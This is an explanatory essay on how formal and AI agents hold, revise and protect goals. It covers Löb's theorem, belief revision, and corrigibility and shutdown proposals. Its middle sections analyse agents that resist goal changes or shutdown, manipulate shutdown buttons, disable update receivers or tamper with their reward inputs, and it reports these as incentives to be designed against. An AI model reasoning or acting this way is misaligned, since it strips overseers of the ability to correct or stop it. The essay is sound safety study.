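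The proof is short because the agent makes only one decision, so there is no later decision for it to trust. Demski and colleagues then turn to an agent that decides one step at a time. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press is red, then pressing red has an expected value of 4 dollars and pressing green only 2, so it presses red. An agent like this would have reason to modify itself. The theorem for such agents has to assume that they don't face coordination problems like this, and Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" by the agent that its own decisions are good.

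Present-day systems that rewrite their own code don't use proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from approving successors, but they can still approve the wrong ones. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between a coding agent's score on a programming benchmark and its ability to improve itself. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent's descendants will do well.

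### The obstacle without goals

The trouble comes from the rule that a robot acts only on proofs, not from treating goals as axioms. In the argument about successors, G could be any statement, and the robots could store it as a premise, a condition or a utility function. A robot that demands a proof before acting runs into Löb's theorem even if its goal is a preference. It can avoid the theorem by reasoning with probabilities instead, even if its goal is an axiom. The kind of goal does affect which remedies work, as the consistency waterfall showed with "never" and "eventually".

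The same theorem also causes trouble in logics that don't involve goals. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, and adds sentences that refer to what the agent itself knows or believes. One of these logics, KD45, has an axiom that an agent doesn't believe contradictions, written □⊥ → ⊥, where □ means "the agent believes that" and ⊥ is a contradiction. The logic also satisfies the conditions from which Löb's theorem follows, so the agent does believe ⊥. The paper proposes two weaker logics that block this derivation but still give a reasonable account of knowledge and belief.

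Sometimes the loop is useful. Levine describes a program called FairBot that plays a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot can read the other player's code, and it cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will. When two FairBots play, each one's move seems to depend on a proof about the other's. But if there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. "Both cooperate" is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem, it is provable, so the two FairBots cooperate. The same kind of argument makes the other program take the 5 dollars.

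## Whether goals can be revised as axioms and beliefs are

A robot can trust its own reasoning and still have a goal that its designers later want to change. Logicians have a detailed theory of how a reasoner should revise its beliefs, and one could try to apply it to goals.

### Making room for a new belief

The standard theory comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is known as AGM after their initials. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set K that includes everything its members imply, and describes three operations on K:

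- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p but keeps the set consistent, as long as p isn't itself a contradiction.

One can build revision from the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise its beliefs to include p, the reasoner first gives up ¬p, if it believed ¬p, and then adds p. This is called the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi.

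Suppose the courier robot believes that Mill Street is clear, and that if Mill Street is clear, today's trip takes ten minutes. But the trip takes half an hour. Before the robot can add this fact, it has to stop believing that the trip takes ten minutes. That belief follows from the other two, so the robot has to give up one of them as well. Logic doesn't settle which, so the robot needs a ranking, such as how firmly it holds each belief. If it is surer that a clear street means a ten-minute trip than that the street is clear, it gives up the belief that the street is clear. Once it adds the fact that the trip took half an hour, it can infer that the street was blocked.

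An engineer could run the same operations on a list of goals, since they work on sentences of any kind, but she would have no reason to. When an observation contradicts a goal, the agent has a reason to act, not a reason to revise the goal as it would revise a belief. Even the road closure F, which made it impossible to both deliver by noon (D) and avoid the school (Q), didn't show that either goal was a mistake.

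### When formal agents give up a goal

Designers of formal agents therefore have to state separately when an agent may drop a goal. Their models use five main triggers:

- *Achieved:* the robot believes that the parcel has arrived.
- *Impossible:* the robot believes that the parcel can no longer arrive by noon.
- *Reason gone:* the robot wanted to deliver the parcel because it contained medicine for a patient, who has since recovered.
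- *Overridden:* a more important goal conflicts with delivering the parcel.
- *Withdrawn:* the customer cancels the order.

Cohen and Levesque's agents respond to the first two, and in one version of the theory also to the loss of a reason. *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) describes several other models. In one, an agent adopts a goal on request and keeps it until the requester cancels. If the agent learns that the goal is impossible, it still keeps it, and its goals become inconsistent. In a later version, the agent drops goals that it believes it has achieved or can't achieve. In another model, by Célia da Costa Pereira and colleagues, the agent has rules for deriving desires from its beliefs and other desires, and drops any desire that no rule supports any more.

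None of these triggers is evidence that the goal was wrong. When the parcel arrives, the robot has satisfied D. When the customer cancels, the robot drops D because D was an instrumental goal, pursued to serve the customer. A final goal has no further reason behind it, so the robot can't drop it on those grounds. A designer can also write the exceptions into the goal itself, as in "deliver the parcel unless the customer cancels", and this goal stays the same when the customer cancels.

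### Goals that wait their turn

Khan and Lespérance's model lets an agent set a goal aside and take it up again later. The agent has a list of goals in strict order of priority, some of which may conflict. In each situation, it starts with all the futures it considers possible and works down the list. If some of the remaining futures satisfy the next goal, it discards the rest. If none do, it skips the goal, which stays on the list but is inactive. The agent pursues the goals it hasn't skipped.

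Suppose the courier ranks Q above D:

1. At eight, several streets are open. Some futures satisfy both goals, so the robot pursues both.
2. At nine, it learns that the only route open that morning runs past the school. No future satisfies both goals, so D becomes inactive.
3. At half past nine, a fire alarm empties the depot and a marshal sends the robot out past the school. The robot can no longer satisfy Q that morning, so it skips Q, and D becomes active again.

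Nobody had to give the robot D a second time. But Q is now inactive for the rest of the morning, so no goal on the list stops the robot from driving past the school ten more times. A designer who wanted the robot to pass as rarely as possible would have to add another goal.

In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of priority, and knows that the PhD is incompatible with each of the others. At first it pursues wealth and happiness. When it goes bankrupt, wealth becomes impossible, so it pursues the PhD and stops pursuing happiness, even though it could still be happy. They acknowledge that their agent is less committed than a person with intentions, because it reconsiders everything at every step.

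They prove counterparts of some AGM principles, for example that the goals an agent pursues are always consistent, and that adopting either of two logically equivalent goals has the same effect. Other principles carry over less well. In AGM, a revision always accepts the new belief, whereas a new goal goes on the agent's list but may be inactive from the start. AGM's contraction also removes a belief completely unless it is a logical truth, but a goal that the agent drops from its list may still follow from two others that it pursues.

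Da Costa Pereira and colleagues proposed principles specifically for revising goals. Suppose a new desire conflicts with exactly one of the agent's intentions. Under one principle, the agent keeps the intention if it likes the intention at least as much as the desire. Under another, the agent replaces the intention if it likes the desire at least as much. If the agent likes the two equally, both principles apply and they conflict, so the principles need a ranking without ties, like the one in Khan and Lespérance's model.

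That model explains how the goals an agent pursues change with its knowledge. The list of goals itself changes only when the agent performs an action called "adopt" or "drop", and the theory doesn't specify when the agent should do either. In this respect the list resembles a set of axioms, which mathematicians sometimes change.

### Two kinds of support for an axiom

In "Believing the Axioms" (1988), the philosopher Penelope Maddy examined how set theorists defend axioms they can't prove. An axiom has *intrinsic* support if it is plausible in itself or seems to be part of what we mean by a set, and *extrinsic* support if its consequences count in its favor. The axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each, has both kinds. Many people find it obvious, and it is needed to prove many useful theorems in algebra and analysis.

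Consequences can count against an axiom too. Frege's axioms had to be abandoned because they led to a contradiction. The axiom of choice implies that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, but most mathematicians accepted this result and kept the axiom.

A final goal can have something like intrinsic support if it seems worth pursuing for its own sake. Extrinsic support is harder to find because it depends on the goal's consequences, which are the things an agent would do to achieve it, and judging those requires a standard. If the standard is the goal itself, the goal is bound to pass, as when the goal of making as many deliveries as possible is judged by the number of deliveries it leads to.

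One answer is *reflective equilibrium*, a method that Nelson Goodman described for rules of inference and John Rawls later named. People using it compare general principles with judgments about particular cases, and revise whichever they are less sure of until the two agree. Suppose the designers' goal for the robot is to maximize deliveries before noon. They notice that it could make more deliveries by taking a parcel back from the doorstep and delivering it again. They are more sure that this is absurd than that the goal is right, so they change the goal to count each parcel only once. They might also feel uneasy that rude customers get their parcels as promptly as polite ones, but decide on reflection that the goal is right and their unease is misplaced.

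Judgments about cases thus test a goal as consequences test an axiom. They are weaker evidence than observations, because people who start with different judgments may end up in different equilibria. The reversed robot, which would rather lose parcels than deliver them, could reach its own equilibrium if its judgments about cases were reversed too. A robot with one final goal and no separate judgments has nothing to test the goal against, although its designers can still revise the goal if the robot lets them.

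### Nine deliveries or two

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would usually try to keep its goals. Bostrom made a similar argument in the paper that contains his orthogonality thesis. Suppose the courier robot's engineers want to change its goal from delivering parcels to tidying the streets. If it keeps its present goal, it will make 9 deliveries tomorrow. If it accepts the new one, it will make only 2, of parcels that happen to be on its way. Like a Gödel machine, it judges the change by its present goal, so it prefers the 9 deliveries. It would even give up 6 of them to block the change, since the remaining 3 are still more than 2.

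Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more. He also lists four situations in which an agent might change a final goal on purpose:

- Others can see its goals and will treat it differently. If customers trust only robots whose final goals include keeping promises, adding that goal might bring the courier 12 deliveries instead of 9.
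- Others have preferences about what its goals are, and the agent wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store or process than it is worth.

The argument also depends on what else the agent values. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving them all taken together. The same seems true of preserving a goal. If the courier scores 1 for each delivery and 10 for accepting a change its owners ask for, refusing is worth 9 and accepting 12. So Omohundro's conclusion needs an assumption about the contents and weights of the agent's goals. The conclusion also applies only to changes the agent foresees and can prevent. These may not include a shift in what a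 goal's words refer to, or the gradual drift that researchers have observed in language models.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

The argument assumes too that the agent judges the future by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three ways in which an agent could value its own modification:

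- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present function, but predicts it as though a modification would not affect its later actions.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present function, and predicts that its modified self will choose the later actions.

Suppose the courier can install a function that gives it a full 10 points a day whatever happens. With this function, it would wander about and make only 2 deliveries. The three agents would value the options like this:

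| Agent | Keep the present function | Install the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 9 | 2 | Keeps the old one |

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with the instruction "return 1". A hedonistic program makes the change and then has no further reason to play well. An ignorant program might damage itself by accident, because it doesn't count the damage against the action that causes it. A realistic program leaves the function alone, because its modified self would win fewer games.

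Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The proof by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties in any way. Both results concern changes to the utility function, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the function's inputs, for example by altering the chess software so that it reports wins.

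Omohundro's argument holds only for realistic agents, which are also the kind a designer would normally want, since they go on doing the job. But they resist correction for the same reason, so if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will protect it. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose utility function is supposed to improve with learning would want to modify itself to stop learning.

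In a 2022 LessWrong post, nostalgebraist asked why people assume that advanced AI would have fixed goals. As nostalgebraist described it, the usual picture is of a mind with an outer layer, or "wrapper", that contains a final goal and directs all the mind's abilities toward it. Those abilities never examine or change the wrapper. People don't seem to work this way. They use their intelligence to reconsider what they want as well as how to get it, and they are still capable.

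A defender of Omohundro's argument can reply that any agent that compares futures has to use some standard, and that futures in which it keeps its present standard will usually rank higher by that standard. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. That may explain some cases, but someone who chooses to have a child, and expects to care about different things afterwards, may know what they want now. The defender's reply also assumes that one standard governs every choice, which nostalgebraist questioned. Everitt and colleagues' theorem describes what happens if designers build an agent governed by one standard, but it doesn't show that every capable agent works that way.

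### Indifference to the button

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong called an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They concentrated on the case of a shutdown button. As Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their criteria, the agent should:

- shut down if someone presses the button;
- not prevent people from pressing it;
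- not press it or cause others to press it;
- build only successors that also respect shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

A plain utility maximizer has trouble with the second and third. If the courier scores 9 for a normal day and 0 for shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down scores 20 instead, it has a reason to press the button itself.

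*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong had proposed in 2010, compensates the agent for what it loses. Let U_N be the normal utility and U_S the utility of shutting down properly. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + c if somebody does, where

c = E(U_N, given no press) − E(U_S, given a press)

For the courier, c is 9 − 0 = 9, so it expects 9 with or without a press and won't give up anything to change the chance of one.

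Soares and colleagues found that this creates new problems. Whatever the chance of a press, the agent's total expected utility is E(U_N, given no press). The agent can raise this by arranging to be shut down on bad days. Suppose the courier makes 12 deliveries on days when the roads are clear and 6 when they are jammed, and each happens half the time. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is the average, 9. If it gets someone to press the button whenever the roads are jammed, every day without a press is a clear day, so its expected utility rises to 12. But it now averages only 6 deliveries a day, because it is shut down on jammed days. Soares and colleagues called this *managing the news*.

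The courier also has no reason to keep the button working. Days when someone presses it add nothing to the score, so if cutting its wire saved a minute for deliveries, the courier would cut it. It might build a successor without a button for the same reason. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, describes a safety layer for utility maximizers that gives them an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. Holtman's proof covers a large class of environments but excludes hostile ones, which may contain forces strong enough to break the layer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved problem.

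### A correction as evidence

Another approach makes the robot uncertain about its goal so that it can learn from a correction. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied in 2017, the robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that a plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for her decision, and she allows only good plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So it waits, and it treats being switched off as evidence that the plan was bad.

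This approach comes closest to treating a goal the way AGM treats a belief, because the robot revises its estimate of the goal when it gets new information. But the goal of doing what the owner wants stays fixed. Hudson (2025) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the approach requires a robot that already aims at a person's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem.

Whether the robot waits also depends on how reliable the owner is and how sure the robot is. If she judges wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so e must be below 0.4 for waiting to be better than acting. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will wait only if she errs less than 1% of the time. *The Veto Variable* likewise warns that deference weakens when the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident.

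Hudson's own method is meant to work for nearly any goal. Suppose the courier can drive straight to its customers or first make a detour to disable the receiver through which engineers send updates. It can also simply refuse an update at no cost. By its original goal, driving straight there and refusing is worth 9, the detour is worth 8, and driving straight there and accepting is worth 2. Hudson replaces this goal with a new one:

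1. The robot receives a reward as soon as it picks an action, and doesn't care about later rewards.
2. The reward is what the action would be worth under the original goal *if the robot refused all updates*.
3. The robot gets a small bonus for accepting them.

Driving straight to its customers is now worth 9 if the robot refuses the update and slightly more than 9 if it accepts. The detour is worth 8, or slightly more than 8 if it accepts. So the robot drives straight there and accepts the update.

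Hudson tested the method in small grid worlds and in prompted language models. He also proved that it does not reduce performance before an update arrives, but the proof assumes that an action has the same results whatever the robot's goal is. That assumption fails in Bostrom's signalling case, where customers read the robot's code before trusting it. Disabling the receiver must also leave the robot at least slightly worse off, or the robot will have no reason to keep the receiver working.

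### Putting obedience first

Nayebi proposes giving an agent five separate utilities, with weights far enough apart that the higher ones always win:

1. It waits for human approval before acting.
2. It keeps the off-switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids irreversible effects.
5. It does its task.

The weights can be finite because the value of the task is bounded. If no delivery is worth more than 10 points, the designer can give waiting for approval enough weight that no delivery makes up for acting without it. Nayebi proves that the best policy for a single decision meets all the criteria that apply. A second theorem covers a series of decisions, including the creation of successors. It gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent has learned the five utilities with some error.

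One objection is that this agent is safe because it asks permission for everything. A courier that had to wait for approval at every corner would be of little use, and its safety would depend on whoever gave the approval.

The second theorem is also restrictive, because it requires each of its three safety margins to be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times roughly the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, while the sum is more than four times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Larger weights don't help, because they increase both the margins and the amount the margins must exceed. Nayebi mentions adjusting the gaps for patient agents as future work, but it seems the theorem itself would have to change.

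Nayebi also proves that if someone tampers with such an agent, no general procedure can determine in every case whether the altered agent will ever violate the criteria. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task, so blocking it is never the best choice. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper about AI agents, notes that this makes the value of obeying infinitely larger than that of any task. It adds that the solution works only if the surroundings can tolerate a sudden stop, since a courier that obeys by halting on a level crossing isn't safe. *The Law of Stop* also describes a 2026 proposal by Vincent Conitzer to make shutdown the agent's primary goal. Such an agent wouldn't resist shutdown, but it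 might misbehave to bring it about.

### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley, who argued that rational agents needn't be able to compare every pair of options, has used such gaps to design an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The courier would prefer 9 deliveries in a full day to 8, and 4 in a half day to 3. It would have no preference between 9 in a full day and 4 in a half day, so it wouldn't give anything up to avoid being switched off at noon. Such preferences, together with some other conditions, imply that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

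Thorstad's main objection is that agents like Thornley's perform worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button gives the agent more time. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent has two steps, or five if it presses the button, and needs the extra time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button. Thornley's agent chooses at random between a short and a long run, and would still do so if the long run offered a thousand coins. Some of this loss seems unavoidable, since an agent that extends its run to get more coins is doing what the design is meant to prevent, but the designers can still give the agent more time themselves.

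Hudson raises a different problem, which is that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Even if the courier has only a one-in-a-million chance of still running tomorrow, it might spend half of today's battery preparing for tomorrow's round.

The design also addresses shutdown rather than goal revision. If engineers change the goal at breakfast and leave the courier running all day, the day is equally long with either goal. The courier can therefore compare 9 deliveries with 2, and has the same reason as before to refuse the change. To avoid this, the engineers would have to switch the courier off before editing its goal.

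## Whether a fixed statement fixes a goal

Suppose the courier's goal is stored in its memory as the sentence "the parcel is delivered by noon", and nobody edits that sentence for years. The goal could still change if the sentence came to mean something else.

Axioms can also have more than one interpretation. The two axioms about "comes before" were true of both numbers and families. One might hope that adding more axioms would rule out every model except the intended one.

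### Numbers nobody intended

In first-order logic, "for every x" covers individual things but not collections of them. No list of first-order axioms can single out the ordinary whole numbers:

1. Take any axioms that are true of the whole numbers. Add a new name, c, and the statements "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on forever.
2. A proof can use only finitely many of these statements. Those few are all true if c is some large ordinary number, so they don't lead to a contradiction.
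3. The whole list is therefore consistent, and in 1930 Gödel proved that every consistent first-order theory has a model.
4. In that model, c is greater than every ordinary number.

Logicians call c a non-standard number. The goal that the parcel arrives eventually means that it arrives at some step. In a non-standard model that step could be c, so the statement would be true even though the parcel doesn't arrive at step 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary step. A consistent theory can therefore prove that the parcel arrives when it never does. The goal of delivering by noon doesn't have this problem, because noon is a particular ordinary step. If the robot starts at eight and each step takes a second, noon is step 14,400.

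The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that if a first-order theory has an infinite model and the symbols of its language can be listed, it has models of every infinite size. This is surprising for set theory, which proves that there are too many real numbers to pair off with the whole numbers. If set theory is consistent, it has a model with only as many objects as there are whole numbers. The model's real numbers can be paired off with its whole numbers, but that pairing lies outside the model, so it is still true inside the model that no such pairing exists.

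### Putnam's argument about reference

*Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) extended this argument from sets to everything we talk about. If an ideal scientific theory that agrees with every observation is consistent, it has a model, and one can choose the model so that words for observable things apply to the right things. The theory is true under this interpretation even if "electron" refers to something bizarre. Putnam answered that adding that "electron" refers to whatever causes certain readings is "just adding more theory", since one can reinterpret "causes" too.

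He thought computers raise the same problem. If a machine understands its inner language only by having a program for using it, and that program deals only with what is inside the machine, it's unclear how any of its symbols could refer to something outside.

For some goals, the argument has an odd result. Suppose a hospital robot's goal is that no patient carries a certain virus, and no possible test could settle whether anyone does. The robot's theory is then consistent with the goal, so some interpretation makes both true, and under that interpretation the robot has already achieved its goal.

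Putnam's other well-known argument, which changes what words refer to, poses no problem for goals. Suppose "the parcel" refers to the robot's spare wheel, and "is at the customer's" applies to the spare wheel exactly when the parcel is at the customer's. The sentence "The parcel is at the customer's" is then true in the same situations as before, so a robot that acts to make it true still has to deliver the parcel.

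David Lewis and Michael Devitt replied to Putnam that an interpretation can make the description of a requirement true even when the requirement isn't met. The robot's camera responds to parcels whether or not the robot's memory contains a sentence about cameras, and reinterpreting that sentence doesn't change how the camera responds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001, revised 2025), most philosophers seem to accept this kind of reply. Putnam's solution in 1980 was that "either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can". By 2015, according to the entry's notes, he had rejected the argument altogether.

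A goal sentence doesn't determine a goal by itself. The courier robot's sensors, motors and program narrow down what the sentence means, but they may leave several possibilities. Its camera responds to both parcels and photographs of parcels, so "parcel" could mean only real parcels or also photographs of them. The robot will behave the same way on either reading until someone shows it a photograph. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar point about a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "part of a rabbit". *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses this example to question whether an AI system that uses English words must mean the same by them as people do.

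### A corridor with an extra place

As an agent learns, readings of its goal that used to agree can also start to differ. A programmer might define a utility function on the states of an agent's world-model, its description of its surroundings. If the agent adopts a better world-model with different states, the function no longer applies to them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not basic or sharply defined, it has to translate its goal before it can plan.

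In his worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility function assigns 1 to standing at the right end and 0 to standing anywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. In its old world-model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place, so the utility function didn't distinguish them, but in the new model they are different places.

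De Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that assign each place in one world-model to places in the other with certain probabilities. They should pass two tests as well as possible:

- *Movement:* if the agent translates its position into the other world-model, makes a move there and translates the result back, it should get the same answer as by predicting the move directly.
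- *Sight:* a place and its translation should look the same to the agent.

A computer search adjusts the probabilities to reduce the total mismatch. The best translation it found, rounded, was:

| Place in the new corridor | Old place it counts as |
|---|---|
| First | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second or third, with a probability of about a half each |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth | Fourth |

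The translation still doesn't pass the movement test perfectly. If the agent starts at the left end and moves right, it should reach the second place, but predicting the move through the old world-model gives that result a probability of only about 0.7. However, the translated utility function is 1 at the fifth place and 0 elsewhere, so the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

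The result is more arbitrary if the places in between matter. Suppose each old place was worth its distance from the left end, so the values were 0, 1, 2 and 3. The new values are 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Each step used to add 1 point, but the two middle steps now add half a point each.

This can change what the agent does. If the agent loses 0.7 points per step, walking from the left end to the right end of the old corridor gains 3 − 2.1 = 0.9, the most it can get. In the new corridor, walking to the end gains only 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, while stopping after one step gains 0.3, so the agent stops there. If its programmers had meant the actual distance, which was also compatible with the old function, walking to the end would gain 4 − 2.8 = 1.2.

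The search also got stuck at several different translations, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. He called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large world-models. One could avoid the problem by defining utility on the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its world-model changes. But designers usually care about the outside world, and an agent whose utility depends only on its inputs may try to manipulate them.

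### A correct proof of the wrong inequality

A statement can fail to express what its author intended even if its meaning never changes. Levine imagines a tool that takes some assumptions and an inequality, and returns either a proof that software can check or "unknown". A mathematician uses it and gets a correct proof of a weaker statement than she intended. For example, she might want to prove that x² + y² ≥ 2xy for all real numbers, while the formal statement covers only whole numbers.

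Here the symbols have a clear meaning, and the tool has done exactly what the statement requires. Levine traces the failure to the definition of what the tool should do. A proof checker can't catch it, because it compares the proof only with the statement, not with what the mathematician wanted. Writing a goal in formal logic can remove the ambiguity found in, for example, written specifications for language models, but it doesn't guarantee that the goal is right.

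### Carrying a goal from one theory to another

Logicians have a stricter method of translation than de Blanc's. They *interpret* one theory in another by defining all its terms in the other's vocabulary, so that each of its theorems becomes a theorem of the other. For example, one theory of space might start with points and define regions as sets of points, while another starts with regions and defines a point by a series of regions that shrink towards it. Putnam thought that these theories were equivalent as descriptions but logically incompatible from a realist's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the view of Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson, who argued in 2017 that the two are essentially the same theory. A robot that had to reach a certain point could switch between them and keep its goal, because in the region-based theory it would have to end up inside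 every region in the series.

This works because neither theory is a correction of the other. One theorem about the four-place corridor was that three moves to the right take the agent from the left end to the right end. That is false in the five-place corridor, so no translation can preserve all the old theorems while keeping the meanings of "move", "left end" and "right end".

A goal may change even when every theorem still holds. In the projective geometry of the plane, where any two lines meet at a point, swapping the words "point" and "line" in any theorem gives another theorem. But the swap turns the goal of drawing three points on one line into the goal of drawing three lines through one point.

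### Concepts that world-models must share

Some concepts may be hard for any good world-model to leave out. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them by different hidden quantities. Suppose the observations are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, and one agent explains what they have in common by their temperature. Temperature has two useful properties here:

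- *Mediation:* if one knows the temperature, the state of one part provides no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy:* one can work out the temperature from either part alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden quantity with both properties a natural latent. They proved that if the other agent's hidden quantity satisfies mediation, it determines the temperature, however strange that agent's concepts are. This is because that quantity must contain anything the two parts have in common, including the temperature.

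This guarantee also requires redundancy. The other agent could use the full state of one part as its hidden quantity, since this trivially satisfies mediation. The first agent's concept would then have to be recoverable from that part alone. A coin's exact bias explains what two single flips have in common, but it fails this test because nobody can work it out from one flip. With two batches of 1,000 flips, however, one can usually tell from either batch which side the coin favours, so this coarser fact comes close to satisfying redundancy.

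The theorem holds approximately if mediation and redundancy hold only approximately. It gives some reason to think that de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent could keep its goal after learning quantum physics. But both world-models have to make the same predictions about the observations in question, and the two corridors give different predictions about where three steps lead. Natural latents also don't always exist, and it's unclear whether a concept such as harm comes close to being one. Even when one exists, the theorem guarantees only that the new world-model contains the necessary information. The agent's program still has to find that information and attach the goal to it.

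### Goals that name something undiscovered

A goal can also refer to a property that the agent doesn't yet understand. People wanted water long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and from the discovery they learned more about what they wanted without acquiring a new goal. Putnam helped develop a theory of reference on which a word like "water" refers to a substance in the world, even if speakers can't define it.

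A designer could allow for her own mistakes by stating a goal in terms that name a real property. Suppose people in 1800 had told a machine to promote human welfare. Many of them would have expected it to leave slavery in place. If "human welfare" names a real property, the machine could have discovered that they were wrong without changing its goal. This is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because the machine would be learning what its goal involves rather than deriving a goal from the facts.

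It is difficult to make the words name the right property. A machine that learned "welfare" from examples might take it to mean whatever people approve of, since the examples probably fit both meanings. There may also be no single property that a word names. In the nineteenth century, chemists found that "jade" covered two different minerals, and a robot with the goal of collecting jade couldn't have learned from chemistry alone whether to collect both.

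### Are final goals unstable?

A recent paper makes a much stronger claim. McFadzean (2025), in *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, argues that fixed final goals are unstable in any agent that reflects on its world-model and improves it. The paper is dated 16 December 2025 and lists the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author. It appeared on the website of the project it belongs to, and there is no sign that a journal or independent reviewers have assessed it. Its argument goes roughly like this:

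1. A written goal is a finite string of symbols, which an agent has to interpret using its world-model.
2. Two world-models can make the same predictions but lead to different interpretations of the goal.
3. A reflective agent keeps changing its world-model as it learns.
4. Its predictions may settle down without its interpretation of the goal settling down.
5. So fixed final goals are unstable.

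The first four steps are plausible, but the last doesn't follow from them. McFadzean's theorem is only that intelligence, accurate predictions, reflection and learning don't guarantee a fixed goal, and that an agent with a stable goal needs something more, such as a privileged set of concepts or a link to things outside it. Intelligence doesn't guarantee that people stay in the same town either, but that doesn't mean it makes them move. To show that goals are unstable, one would have to show that improving a world-model tends to change the goal.

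The corridor agent's goal of standing at the right end survived a change of world-model because de Blanc supplied a rule for translating it. McFadzean would count this rule as the extra structure that the theorem requires. But designers have to supply some interpretation anyway, or the agent couldn't act on the goal. They also need a way to update that interpretation, and this point seems to be the useful part of McFadzean's argument.

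McFadzean also warns that an agent could raise its score by reinterpreting its goal. The courier, for example, could start counting parcels in its van as delivered. An agent that judges this change by its present interpretation would reject it, for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its utility function. This defence fails if the agent has just learned that its present interpretation rests on a false model of the world.

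McFadzean's remedy is to constrain how an agent may reinterpret its goal, much as conservation laws constrain physical changes. De Blanc's two tests were constraints of this kind. They kept the agent at the right end but gave the middle place a rather arbitrary value.

The argument therefore shows that goals depend on interpretation, but not that they are unstable. Some goals probably survive learning better than others. McFadzean accepts that the goal of producing an exact pattern of bits is stable, though trivial. A goal about temperature could survive a revolution in physics, while one about human flourishing might change whenever the agent revised its view of what people are.

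## Whether trained AI systems hold goals in any of these forms

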